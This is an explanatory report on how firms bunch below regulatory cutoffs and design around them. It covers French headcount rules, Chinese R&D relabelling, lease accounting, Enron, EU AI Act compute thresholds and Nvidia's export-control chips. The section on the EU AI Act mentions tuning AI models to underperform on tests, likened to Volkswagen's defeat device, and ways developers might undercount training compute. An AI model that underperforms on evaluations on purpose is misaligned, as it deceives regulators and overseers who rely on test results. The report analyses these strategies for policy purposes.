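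Payroll data do not show every way around the cutoff. France Stratégie (2025), a policy research body attached to the French government, agrees that the effects are much weaker in the payroll declarations than in the tax returns. It also cites Perraudin and colleagues, who found that firms used subcontractors to avoid the cutoffs between 1984 and 2003 while their business kept growing. Such a firm's payroll records are accurate, because the subcontracted workers are on another company's payroll. But the smooth payroll distribution in 2006 suggests that by then few firms near 50 were using subcontractors to stop at exactly 49.

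### Research spending in China

China's InnoCom programme offers a lower corporate tax rate to firms that spend a large enough share of their sales on research. Here firms benefit from being above the cutoff, so they have a reason to spend more on research or to label more of their existing spending as research. Before 2008, a firm had to spend 5 per cent of its sales on research to qualify. A reform that year lowered the requirement for larger firms and raised it for small ones. The tax rate for qualifying firms stayed at 15 per cent, while the general rate for Chinese-owned firms fell from 33 to 25 per cent.

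Chen and colleagues studied the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011, along with survey data for the two previous years. After the reform, firms bunched only at the cutoff for their size, which was 6 per cent for small firms, 4 for medium firms and 3 for large ones. Before the reform, they bunched at 5 per cent. Large foreign-owned firms, which already had low tax rates before 2008, did not bunch until the reform took those rates away, and then they bunched at 3 per cent. Other explanations, such as a preference for certain ratios, cannot easily account for bunching that moves with the rule.

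| Annual sales (yuan) | Cutoff for research spending, share of sales | Average rise in reported research spending, 2011 | Firms able to respond that did not, 2011 | Drop in other administrative costs at the cutoff, share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 million | 6% | 10.3% | 79.6% | 1.4% |
| 50 to 200 million | 4% | 17.2% | 57.4% | 1.3% |
| Over 200 million | 3% | 24.5% | 49.9% | 0.8% |

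The rise in the third column is an average over all firms in the omitted range, including those that did not respond. Many firms stayed below the cutoff because the programme also required them to employ enough graduates, sell enough high-tech products and pass a special audit.

Some of the rise came from relabelling other spending as research. Chinese accounting rules class research as an administrative expense, alongside items such as office equipment and business travel. If a firm relabels travel costs as research, its reported research spending rises and its other administrative costs fall by the same amount. The last column shows this drop, which for large firms equals about 26 per cent of the research spending they needed to qualify. The researchers found no drop when they tested each group at another group's cutoff.

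A firm can also raise the share of sales it spends on research by understating its sales. Chen and colleagues found no sign of this at the cutoffs, nor did they find firms inflating their sales to reach a size category with a lower requirement. They suggest two reasons. China's value-added tax creates invoices that link each firm to its customers and suppliers, so the tax office has an outside record of sales. Managers also dislike understating sales because their superiors judge them by that figure. Firms instead manipulated their reported research spending, which only they could break down.

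To separate real from relabelled spending, the researchers built a model in which each firm chooses how much research to do and how much other spending to relabel as research. They set its parameters so that simulated firms matched the actual ones on measures including the pile, the drop in administrative costs, and productivity on each side of the cutoff. They estimated that firms had relabelled an average of 24.2 per cent of the research spending they reported. The share ranged from 4.3 per cent for firms at the tenth percentile to 42.3 per cent at the ninetieth. Most firms that responded did some of both, and the median firm increased its actual research spending by 16.4 per cent.

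The split depends on the model, and administrative costs may also have dropped for legitimate reasons, because firms started to count research they had previously overlooked or moved money from administration to research. When the researchers assumed that a quarter of the drop was real, the estimated cost of relabelling rose slightly and the other estimates hardly changed. If most of the drop was real, the relabelled share would be much lower than 24 per cent.

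In the model, relabelling also depends on the incentive and on enforcement. A small exaggeration costs a firm little, but the cost rises steeply as the false share grows. A larger reward makes a larger exaggeration worthwhile. With a cutoff of 6 per cent, lowering the programme's tax rate from 21 to 10 per cent raised the relabelled share by almost ten percentage points. A cutoff can also help the authorities enforce a rule. Under an ordinary tax credit, every firm can claim for its research, so inspectors have to spread their attention across all of them. A cutoff leaves fewer claimants to audit, and in the model it can therefore be the cheaper way to encourage real research when relabelling is easy.

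The choice of measure also affects how easily companies can manipulate it. Under the minimum tax that Waseem studied, Pakistani companies pay tax on profits or turnover, whichever produces the larger bill. The published version of that study, *Production versus Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity* (Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2015), estimates that taxing turnover reduces evasion by up to 60 to 70 per cent of corporate income. A turnover tax distorts production because it ignores a company's costs, but a company cannot reduce it by inventing costs. Regulators may accept a cruder measure because it is harder to manipulate.

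### Companies under $75 million and banks under $10 billion

Many important provisions of American securities law apply only to companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outsiders) of at least $75 million (Dharmapala 2023). One is the requirement in Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 that an outside auditor check a company's internal controls. Between 2003 and 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed compliance with Section 404 for companies below that threshold.

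Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that some companies stayed under the line by investing less, paying out more cash to shareholders, reducing the number of shares held by outsiders and disclosing more bad news. Investing less is a real change that can hurt the business, whereas moving shares from outsiders to insiders lowers the float but need not change what the company does. *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) considers another method, borrowing money instead of issuing shares. It concludes that this is probably costly, because smaller companies are already more likely to have heavy debts and a high risk of bankruptcy.

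GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that companies generally paid more for audits after they lost their exemption. In its sample of 96 companies, those without an exemption had compliance costs 19 per cent higher than those with one, but the costs were proportionally higher for the smaller, exempt companies. The sample was not representative, so the 19 per cent difference may not apply to companies in general.

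American banks face a comparable cutoff at $10 billion in total assets. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 places banks above it under the supervision of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and caps the fees they collect on debit card payments. The cap covers every payment, so a bank that grows from $9.9 billion to $10.1 billion earns less on all its debit card business. Unlike a taxpayer, a bank can merge with another bank and go from well below the cutoff to well above it in one step. If banks do this, the distribution of bank sizes will have a gap above the cutoff, but some of the banks missing from the gap will have grown past it instead of holding back.

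### Limits of the method

A cutoff can create a strong incentive without producing a pile, because friction can keep people from responding to it. A pile can also appear for reasons unrelated to the rule. People tend to report round numbers, and lawmakers tend to choose them as cutoffs, so some cases will cluster at 50,000 whether or not a tax changes there. Researchers can check for this by looking at other round numbers where no rule changes, or at the same number in years without the rule.

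Even a genuine pile does not by itself show how strongly people respond. Suppose a pile at 49 employees contains 100 extra firms. If 100 firms would have had each size just above the cutoff, the pile could be all the firms that would have had 50 employees. If only 25 would have had each size, the same pile would take all the firms from 50 to 53, a response four times as large. Researchers cannot count these firms directly because they moved, so they estimate the number from the fitted curve, which assumes that the counts would have continued smoothly across the gap.

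Sören Blomquist and co-authors showed in 2021 how much bunching estimates depend on this assumption. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) explains that a pile is compelling evidence that people respond to a cutoff if the distribution would otherwise have been smooth, but that estimating the size of the response requires much stronger assumptions. In *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021) tested how estimates for the Earned Income Tax Credit varied with the assumptions used. The estimates stayed about the same for unmarried self-employed people but not for married ones.

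This problem is less severe for notches than for kinks because notches create both a pile and missing mass, which gives researchers two measurements. Kleven and Waseem used the missing mass in the dominated region to calculate a lower bound on people's responsiveness, and the point where the actual and counterfactual counts meet again to calculate an upper bound. Researchers can also replace the fitted curve with real data from a time or place without the cutoff, as Chen and colleagues did in one of their checks with the large foreign-owned firms.

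The critique matters less to a regulator who only wants to know whether firms are avoiding a rule, because a pile just below the cutoff is enough to show that they are. The size of the response matters for predicting what would happen if the regulator moved the cutoff or changed the duties.

### Applying this evidence to AI developers

A compute threshold is a notch, and developers calculate their own compute, much as French firms declared their own headcount. Developers could therefore respond in the same ways, but the statistical method needs far more cases than exist in AI.

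In the earlier example of 20 models a year in each tenfold range of compute, an average of about four models would fall in the band just below the line without any avoidance. If the four that would have fallen just above it all stopped short, the average below the line would rise to eight. Chance alone would produce eight or more models in that band in about one year in twenty, so a researcher might treat a count of eight as evidence of avoidance. But even if the true average were eight, the count would be lower than eight in about 45 years in 100, and the researcher would miss complete avoidance in those years even with perfect figures for every model. Pooling several years would help, but developers' plans and methods change quickly, so older models would be a poor guide to what developers would have done without the rule.

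A comparison group is also hard to find for AI thresholds. The 50-employee cutoff applied only in France, so French firms can be compared with American ones. But a developer that sells the same model in Europe and the United States has to consider the European threshold wherever it trains, so few large developers are unaffected by it.

The Chinese programme had one enforcement advantage over compute thresholds. Its firms wanted to be above the cutoff, so they had to apply, and the authorities could audit every applicant. A developer that undercounts its compute to stay below 10^25 FLOP has no reason to notify the European Commission. To find such developers, the Commission would have to examine companies that have not notified it, just as French labour inspectors would have had to examine firms that declared 49 employees.

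The evidence also suggests that some numbers in AI law are easier to manipulate than others. Chinese firms' sales were recorded on invoices held by other companies, and firms did not falsify them near the cutoffs. The $500 million revenue test in California, New York and Illinois uses a similar figure, which customers' records can help confirm. Training compute is more like Chinese firms' research spending, because a developer decides which of its training runs and experiments count toward a given model. Outsiders who know only how many chip-hours a company bought cannot check that decision.

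Regulators don't have to depend on statistics because there are so few developers. Tax authorities cannot interview 300,000 firms about why they stopped just below a threshold, but a regulator could ask every developer with a model between, say, 60% and 100% of the AI threshold for its original training plan, logs and cloud bills. If the developer planned a larger run and cut it shortly before training, that would be evidence of a real response. A large run recorded under a separate project would suggest a reporting response.

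## Legal case studies of creative compliance

A regulator with only a few developers to watch can ask each of them why it stopped short of a threshold. Legal researchers have used much the same method on tax and company accounts, asking lawyers and accountants how they plan around a rule. The best-known work of this kind is a 1991 article and a 1999 book by Doreen McBarnet, a British scholar of law and society, and Christopher Whelan. They argue that a precise rule gives skilled advisers a specification to design around. When regulators write a new rule to cover the resulting arrangement, the advisers design around that too.

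### How a rule becomes a specification

In the working paper *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, McBarnet (2001) describes the ways people respond to a tax bill. Some pay willingly, some complain and pay, and some hide their income. Those who can afford lawyers may rearrange their affairs so they can claim the tax doesn't apply, which is creative compliance. Their advisers search the law for gaps and exemptions a client could fit into. They also look for rigid definitions and thresholds, because these show exactly what a client has to change.

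British financial firms twice changed how they paid staff to avoid national insurance contributions, a payroll tax on employers and employees. The tax applied to wages but at one time not to shares, so firms paid part of their staff's salaries in shares that could be sold at once. The government then extended the tax to payments in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange. Firms responded by paying in fine wine, which staff could also sell for cash but which was not traded on such an exchange.

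Company accounts provided a more elaborate case. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled the composition of B's board. A had to include its subsidiaries in its group accounts. If A wanted to borrow heavily without showing the debt, it needed to control a company that met neither test.

Advisers created a type of company known as an orphan subsidiary. Company A and its bank each held half of the shares and appointed half of the directors. But each of A's directors had two votes and each of the bank's had one, so on a board of four A would win by four votes to two. Well-known companies routinely used such devices in the 1980s to improve their reported profits and assets.

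In 1981, prosecutors won a case against directors of the Argyll group for including in their accounts a company that they effectively controlled but had not yet fully acquired. The Department of Trade then stressed that companies must follow the legal definitions strictly. Advisers later cited the case to argue that directors had no choice but to leave orphan subsidiaries out of the accounts.

Parliament replaced the definition in 1989. The new one covered any entity in which the parent had a participating interest and over which it actually exercised control, and legislators deliberately did not define those terms further. Advisers responded with a joint venture split exactly 50-50. Each partner claimed that neither was in control, so the venture stayed off both partners' accounts.

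McBarnet and Whelan drew on in-depth interviews with lawyers, accountants, business people and regulators, along with statutes, court judgments and enforcement records. Interviews can show which words of a rule an adviser was working from and what the adviser hoped to achieve, which a researcher can't learn from a cluster of firms at 49 employees. Interviews are poor evidence of how common the practice is, however. McBarnet calls it pervasive but doesn't count the companies involved, and a company that simply obeyed the rule would have no scheme to describe. Advisers may also exaggerate their own ingenuity.

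### Broad principles and how they shrink

British regulators tried to end the cycle by writing broad principles instead of detailed rules. The Accounting Standards Board's FRS 5 required companies to report the substance of their transactions, not just the legal form. The standard took nine years and four drafts because critics called it vague and impractical. Companies demanded guidance, and the Board provided detailed examples that some advisers treated as a new set of rules.

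The courts had a similar experience with tax. In the *Ramsay* case in the early 1980s, they looked through a circle of loans, share deals and liquidations that created an artificial loss. The judges remarked that the scheme was over by lunch and had no business purpose. Advisers used these remarks as a guide to designing later schemes. They spread the schemes over a longer period, built in some uncertainty about the outcome and gave each one a business purpose, recorded in careful minutes.

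Officials can also be reluctant to use broad powers. From 1991, Britain's Financial Reporting Review Panel could challenge accounts that followed every specific rule but did not give a "true and fair view". By 2001, the panel had never used this power against creative compliance and had applied FRS 5 only once, to a small company.

McBarnet doubts the explanation that the new regime had ended the schemes, because other observers still saw many aggressive accounts. She thinks the panel was cautious because a defeat in court would have shown every company the limits of its power. Companies that don't know how far a power reaches may behave more carefully, but this effect fades if officials never use the power.

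### The 90 per cent lease test

American lease accounting went through the same cycle with a numerical threshold. A company that borrows money to buy a machine reports the machine as an asset and the loan as a debt. A company that leases the machine for most of its useful life is in nearly the same position, but for decades it could report only the yearly rent.

Standard-setters had known about the problem since at least 1949, according to *History of lease accounting* (2007), a staff paper of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). A 1962 study recommended recording every lease, since each gives the company a right to use property. American standard-setters instead continued to require this only for leases that were in substance purchases. By 1964 they had noticed that companies were recording few even of these, and decided that the criteria needed clarifying. Loosely worded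 criteria had already failed when their successor, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), introduced percentage thresholds in 1976.

Under the FASB's rule, a company had to record a lease as an asset and a debt if the lease met any one of four tests:

- The company would own the asset by the end of the lease.
- The company could buy the asset at a price well below its expected value.
- The lease lasted for at least 75 per cent of the asset's economic life.
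- The present value of the minimum payments came to at least 90 per cent of the asset's fair value.

Present value is what future payments are worth today, after a deduction for interest. A lease that met none of the tests was an operating lease, so the company reported the rent as an expense and disclosed its future payments only in the notes to the accounts.

Suppose a company wants a machine that costs $1 million and will last ten years. It signs a seven-year lease, which at 70 per cent of the machine's life passes under the 75 per cent test. The lease includes no transfer of ownership and no cheap purchase option. With a yearly payment of P at the end of each year and an interest rate of 8 per cent, the present value is:

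P × (1 − 1.08^−7) / 0.08 = 5.206 × P

The payments must be $172,865 a year to reach 90 per cent of the machine's value. The table compares this lease with one written at 89 per cent, for a company that already has $1 million of debt and $1 million of equity.

| | Lease at 90 per cent | Lease at 89 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment | $172,865 | $170,944 |
| Present value of the payments | $900,000 | $890,000 |
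| What the machine must be worth after seven years for its owner to earn 8 per cent | $171,382 | $188,521 |
| Debt added to the company's balance sheet | $900,000 | None |
| Ratio of debt to equity | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Cutting the rent by $1,921 a year, about 1 per cent, keeps $900,000 of debt off the balance sheet. This is a notch, because one percentage point changes how the company accounts for the whole lease. The machine's owner takes slightly more risk, since its return now depends on the machine being worth about $17,100 more when the lease ends.

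The parties can also change the calculation while leaving the deal almost as it was. If the accountants use an interest rate of 8.5 per cent, the original payments of $172,865 have a present value of only about $884,800, which is below the threshold. The test also counted only minimum payments. If the contract sets a fixed rent of $160,000 and adds a usage charge that both sides expect to come to $12,865 a year, the present value of the fixed rent is about 83 per cent of the machine's value.

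Many companies began restructuring their leases as soon as the 1976 lease accounting rule appeared, with help from lawyers, lenders, investment banks and accountants. After the Enron scandal, Congress told the SEC to study what companies were keeping off their balance sheets. The SEC (2005) announced that its staff had found leases whose terms clustered just short of the bright lines, so companies accounted very differently for leases with similar economic effects.

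More than three-quarters of the 200 companies the staff examined kept such obligations off their balance sheets, according to Accounting Today's *SEC Issues Recommendations for Lease, Pension Standards*. From this sample, the staff estimated that American companies owed about $1.25 trillion in future payments under operating leases, as reported in Mondaq's *Off Balance Sheet Arrangements Report and Recommendations of the SEC*. That total is a poor measure of avoidance because it includes ordinary short rentals that nobody designed around a test. The staff also did not convert it to present value, as the magazine CFO pointed out.

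The leasing industry disputed that companies engineered leases to avoid recording them. A document from ELFA, the industry's American trade body, puts "structured" leases at only 1 per cent of new business in 2004. But there the word means synthetic leases, a special type, so the figure would exclude an ordinary lease that the parties had priced at 89 per cent.

The FASB tried to keep up by adding to the rule. A paper on ELFA's website counts nine amendments, six interpretations and 12 technical bulletins, and reports almost universal agreement that the rule had still failed to achieve its aim.

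In February 2016, the FASB issued a new lease standard, which EY's *Lease accounting* (2017) describes alongside a similar international one. The FASB standard puts most leases on the balance sheet and no longer requires bright-line tests, according to Deloitte's *FASB’s New Standard Brings Most Leases Onto the Balance Sheet*. Companies still sort leases into two types, but the criteria now refer to "the major part" of an asset's life and "substantially all" of its value, as IAS Plus' *Retail & Distribution Spotlight* shows. A company can use 90 per cent as its own threshold for "substantially all", but the choice matters much less now that both types go on the balance sheet.

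The new standard also created a threshold, because companies may leave leases of 12 months or less off the balance sheet, according to the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. A company therefore has a reason to sign for 12 months rather than 13. It is unlikely to do this with a factory it needs for seven years, because the owner could raise the rent or find another tenant after the first year.

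### Enron and the 3 per cent convention

The energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001, exploited another percentage threshold. Companies often create separate entities to hold assets or carry out a single deal. Accountants generally let a company leave such an entity out of its accounts if an independent investor put in 3 per cent of the value of the entity's assets and held voting control. An entity with $100 million in assets needed only $3 million from outside, even if the company had fixed the entity's activities in advance and the investor could change nothing important.

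Enron reported debts of $10.2 billion for 2000. The court-appointed bankruptcy examiner concluded that it would have reported $22.1 billion without its special-purpose entities and other accounting techniques, including loans presented as commodity trades. The 3 per cent convention for outside equity in these entities explains only part of the difference, and some of Enron's accounting broke the rules. The FASB later introduced a test based on who bears an entity's risks and receives its rewards.

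### Narrow rules, broad standards and intent

In *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, Duke law professor Samuel Buell finds serious faults in each of the usual ways criminal and corporate law deal with evasion. Lawmakers can keep a narrow rule and tolerate evasion, but this is a mistake if much of the harmful activity takes place near the line or moves there. They can keep issuing new narrow rules, as the FASB did, but this is expensive and may leave the law a step behind. They can adopt a broad standard, but it will cover conduct that deserves no punishment and give enforcers too much discretion.

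Buell also notes that when people change their behaviour in response to a rule, sometimes the rule has simply deterred them. The law fails only if the new activity undermines its purpose as much as the old one did. By this measure, a developer that settles for a weaker model may not defeat the purpose of the EU's threshold, but one that sells paired models behind a single interface probably does.

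He proposes that courts identify evaders by their state of mind, building on existing good-faith doctrines. If two developers each stopped at 0.98 × 10^25 FLOP, one because it had run out of chips and the other because its lawyers told it to, a good-faith inquiry could treat them differently. But a developer's state of mind is hard to prove. After *Ramsay*, advisers learned to write a business purpose into the minutes, and a developer could as easily record a technical reason for stopping. A developer may also have had both technical and legal reasons.

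David Weisbach, an American tax scholar, argues that lawmakers should draw lines where people are least willing to swap an activity on one side for one on the other. By this standard, the 90 per cent test was badly placed, because a lease at 89 per cent was an almost perfect substitute for one at 90 per cent. The 12-month limit is better placed, at least for property that a company needs for years.

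Training compute is continuous, so a developer can always train a nearly identical model just below any threshold. But lawmakers can set the threshold at a level where developers lose a lot by stopping short. In the earlier worked example, making a run at the threshold ten times as expensive lowered the upper end of the range of developers that stopped short from 1.63 to 1.19 times the threshold. However, the level at which developers are least willing to stop may have little to do with the level at which models become dangerous.

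Defenders of precise rules argue that people should know in advance what the law requires, and that officials should treat like cases alike and should not be able to decide afterwards whom the law covers. After *Ramsay*, British solicitors' and accountants' bodies complained of uncertainty, retrospective effect and arbitrary power. A 1999 Australian government review called for assurance that the country's general anti-avoidance rule would not catch people who used the tax law's features in an ordinary way. Even the chairman of Britain's accounts panel called its powers "draconian". Companies often ask for precision, and many of the bright-line rules in American accounting exist because companies and their auditors requested them.

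The strongest argument for fixed thresholds is that they give notice. A developer needs to know before it starts training which duties will apply, and it can work this out more easily from a number than from a phrase such as "high impact capabilities". The argument about equal treatment is weaker, as the lease test showed. A company could keep both a one-month and a ten-year lease of the same building off its balance sheet, but had to account in opposite ways for two leases that were one percentage point apart on either side of the threshold.

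The legal scholar Picciotto (2004) argues in *Constructing Compliance*, a draft paper for a workshop on tax havens, that people interpret a rule partly by what they think it ought to mean. He questions the assumption, behind much of this debate, that everyone agrees on what a rule means and some people choose to get around it. If companies, their advisers and officials share a view of a rule's purpose, they reach a shared meaning by dealing with one another. Someone whom an official sees as an avoider may sincerely believe they have complied.

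One of his examples is the British rule that taxed resident companies on their worldwide income. Parliament had not defined where a company resides, and in the late nineteenth century companies began to contest the tax authority's view. The courts decided that a company resides at its place of "central management and control". In 1906, the House of Lords held that De Beers was resident in Britain because its directors met in London to make the main decisions, although its mines, head office and general meetings were in South Africa.

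Multinational companies later used the same test to their advantage. They set up offshore subsidiaries to provide loans or insurance, arranged for them to be controlled there, and deducted the interest and premiums from their British profits. Sir William Vestey, a meat importer, had moved his group's headquarters to Argentina in 1915. He told a royal commission that he did not want to escape tax and only wanted to pay what his foreign competitors paid. Picciotto sees this as a dispute about what a fair rule would be, and doubts that "game-playing" is the right word, since players of a game agree on the rules.

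If he is right, some developers that leave a fine-tuning run or a failed experiment out of their compute total may honestly read the rule that way. Discussion with the regulator might correct them, while penalties would do little. But Vestey had a great deal of money at stake, and a company's view of what a rule should mean often matches its interests. Picciotto favours broad principles combined with specific rules that serve as examples rather than a complete list. FRS 5 had a similar structure, but some advisers treated its examples as rules.

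### Avoision and the EU AI Act

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) apply this way of thinking to AI law in *Red Teaming AI Policy*. They borrow red teaming from computer security, where specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, and use it to look for conduct that defeats a law's purpose without clearly breaking it. They call this avoision, a blend of "avoidance" and "evasion". The term means almost the same as creative compliance.

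By some estimates, complying with the EU AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some AI systems and add up to 17 per cent to development costs. The Act's highest fines, €35 million or 7 per cent of global revenue, make it risky to break the law openly. A company therefore gains most from conduct that lowers its costs while staying within the Act's wording.

Yew and colleagues include a strategy only if it complies with the letter of the Act, runs against the Act's intent and makes economic sense for the company. They sort the strategies into three tiers by how much of the Act still applies to a company that uses them successfully.

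| Tier | What the company does | Possible example under the Act | Precedent in another field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Places its system outside the Act altogether | A person outside the EU makes decisions with the help of AI output, and only the decisions reach EU users | Seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals, because EU rules covered only genetic modification |
| Exemptions | Fits its work into an exemption | The company classes commercial work as research, or releases a model as open source but withholds its documentation | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research |
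| Categories | Moves to a category with lighter duties | The company presents a product for schools as a general-purpose model, or keeps a model under 10^25 FLOP | Chrysler designed its 2001 "mini-cruiser" to count as a light truck under American environmental rules |

The compute threshold belongs to the tier on categories. The researchers describe several ways to stay below it. A developer may find that a smaller model performs as well as a large one, distil a large model into one that falls below the threshold, or spread training across many devices, some of them outside its control. Spreading out the training makes the total compute hard to measure and gives the developer an excuse for not knowing that it had crossed the threshold.

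These strategies don't all meet the researchers' conditions equally well. If a small model is as capable as a large one, the developer has found a better way to train, and the problem lies in using compute as a measure of risk. The excuse about measurement is legally weak because the Act's presumption depends on the compute actually used. Ignorance might explain a late notice, but it would not bring the model below the threshold.

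Yew and colleagues also count as avoision the tuning of models to underperform on tests, and compare it with the software that Volkswagen installed to lower its cars' emissions during testing. Volkswagen broke the law, so its case is a better example of evasion. Choosing only the benchmarks on which a model does badly fits their definition of avoision more closely.

Some of the strategies may fail in court. Using a human decision-maker abroad works only if a judge accepts that the person's decision, and not the AI output behind it, reaches EU users. However, the Act's preamble extends the law to output that a company intends for use in the Union. The researchers acknowledge that no court had yet interpreted the Act and that rulings could make some strategies implausible. They add that loopholes may be unavoidable in written law and sometimes lead to useful innovation.

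They also state that little avoision under the Act had been documented at the time, which is why they rely on precedents from other fields and countries. They presented the paper in June 2025, more than a month before the duties on general-purpose models began to apply and over a year before the Commission could fine their providers. Companies then had little to avoid, so the shortage of cases is weak evidence about how they behave now that the duties are in force.

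To close the gaps, they recommend independent risk assessments and technical standards, such as one for counting FLOP when training is spread across many devices. With a counting standard, developers could no longer claim that nobody knew the total. If McBarnet and Whelan are right, developers would also learn from it exactly which operations they could leave out of the count.

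## Case studies of chips and platforms designed or counted to fall below a cutoff

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train AI models, has several times sold chips with specifications just below the published limits in US controls on exports to China. The government has changed these controls repeatedly since 2022, partly in response to Nvidia's redesigned chips. Anyone can compare a chip's data sheet with the rule, whereas researchers needed large datasets to find bunching in tax returns and interviews to learn how advisers planned around accounting rules.

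### The 2022 limits and the A800

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, set the original limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). From October 2022, a company needed a licence to send a chip to China if the chip met both of two tests, and BIS would normally refuse the licence.

One test had a cutoff of 600 gigabytes per second for the chip's transfer rate, which is how much data it can exchange with other chips in both directions combined. The other had a cutoff of 4,800 for processing performance, which BIS calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. For both tests, BIS used the highest figure the manufacturer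 claimed in a manual or brochure.

Nvidia's leading chip at the time, the A100, had a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second and a processing score of 4,992. A chip needed a licence only if it met both tests, so Nvidia only had to lower one number. It released the A800, with the same processing score but a transfer rate of 400. In 2023 it released the H800, a version of its next chip, the H100, with the transfer rate cut from 900 to 400 and the processing score left at about 15,800.

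Nvidia produced the A800 quickly because it had advance notice and didn't need a new design, since the chip was an A100 with slower links. The government had told the company by letter in August 2022 that the A100 and H100 would need licences. Nvidia said the A800 went into production in the third quarter of that year, before BIS published the rule.

The rule also covered chips programmable to reach 600 gigabytes per second, so a software limit that a customer could reverse would not have exempted a chip. Nvidia said in November 2022 that the A800 met the government's clear test and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit.

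Transfer rate matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Slower links leave the chips idle some of the time, but engineers can reduce this by reorganising the work. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023, BIS stopped using the transfer rate to decide which chips to restrict (National Law Review, 2023) and introduced two new measures. It explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the original limits could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

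Total processing performance, or TPP, is a more precise version of the old processing score:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Chip makers conventionally count it as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. If a chip has several processing units, BIS adds up their scores. If it can work at several bit lengths, BIS uses the one that gives the highest score.

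Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres, counting only circuits made with advanced, non-planar transistors. BIS added it to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit by using more, smaller chips. The rule also restricted any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. If a company cut an H100, with a TPP of about 15,800 on 814 square millimetres, into four equal pieces, each would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the main cutoff of 4,800. But each would still have a density of about 19 and need a licence. The company would have to cut the chip into ten pieces to get each below 1,600.

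The rule put data-centre chips into two tiers. Chips in the upper tier needed a licence. These were chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 and the dense chips just described. Exporters could send lower-tier chips to China if they notified BIS beforehand. These were less dense chips with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

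Chips that manufacturers neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as gaming chips, were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800. Exporters could ship gaming chips at or above that figure to China after giving prior notice.

### The H20 and the RTX 4090D

Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, 1.3 per cent below the lower tier's cutoff of 2,400. Its density was about 2.9, below the cutoff of 3.2 for chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400. At a TPP of 2,400, the H20 would have fallen into the lower tier, where the density cutoff was 1.6.

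The new rule forced Nvidia to give up a lot of processing speed. The H20 had only 15 per cent of the H100's TPP. But Nvidia kept or improved the features that the rule did not measure. The H20 had the H100's full transfer rate of 900 gigabytes per second, and it read its memory at about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model, so the H20 was much better at running models than one would expect from its TPP.

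Nvidia also adapted its top gaming card, the RTX 4090, which had a TPP of about 5,285. In late December 2023, about ten weeks after BIS announced the new rule, it launched the RTX 4090D for the Chinese market. This card had 11 per cent fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,707, which was 2 per cent below the cutoff of 4,800. Its density was about 7.7, so it would have needed a licence if Nvidia had designed or marketed it for data centres. In principle, Nvidia gained little by staying below the cutoff, since it could have sold the original card after notifying BIS.

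### What Nvidia and officials said

Nvidia maintained that it followed a clear rule. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular cutoff in a way that enabled China to do AI, she would put it under export controls the next day. Later that month, she said Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, as long as they were not the most powerful.

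The two statements are compatible if officials want Nvidia to sell weaker chips but not chips that are weaker only on paper. By that standard, the H20 is easier to defend than the H800. BIS wanted to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers, and the H20 had far less of it than the H100, while the H800 matched the H100's processing speed. This fits Buell's distinction between people whom a rule deters and people who find another way to do the same harm.

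BIS rejected a commenter's argument that companies' sophisticated compliance programmes should reduce the need for new rules, replying that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written". Officials still did not restrict the H20 for well over a year, during which the published rule allowed chips of its kind.

### From cutoffs to licences

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed an export licence for China. According to Nvidia's regulatory filing, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government had stopped using processing speed alone and based the new limit on the features that Nvidia had kept. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase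 commitments, which suggests how much a chip maker can gain by staying below a cutoff.

The government later agreed to license the H20, and in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the 4,800 cutoff. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review.

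According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), exporters had to have H200s tested by a third party in the United States and could ship no more than half as many to China and Macau as to American customers. A 25 per cent tariff applied to H200s imported into the United States on their way to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued that controls should change with technology and that controlled sales would strengthen American industry.

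A chip maker cannot satisfy a sales cap by redesigning its product, and a licence lets officials review each buyer. But the new policy also gave Chinese companies access to chips that Nvidia could not have sold them under the earlier cutoffs. Its effect also depended on Beijing, which restricted H200 imports to encourage the use of Chinese chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

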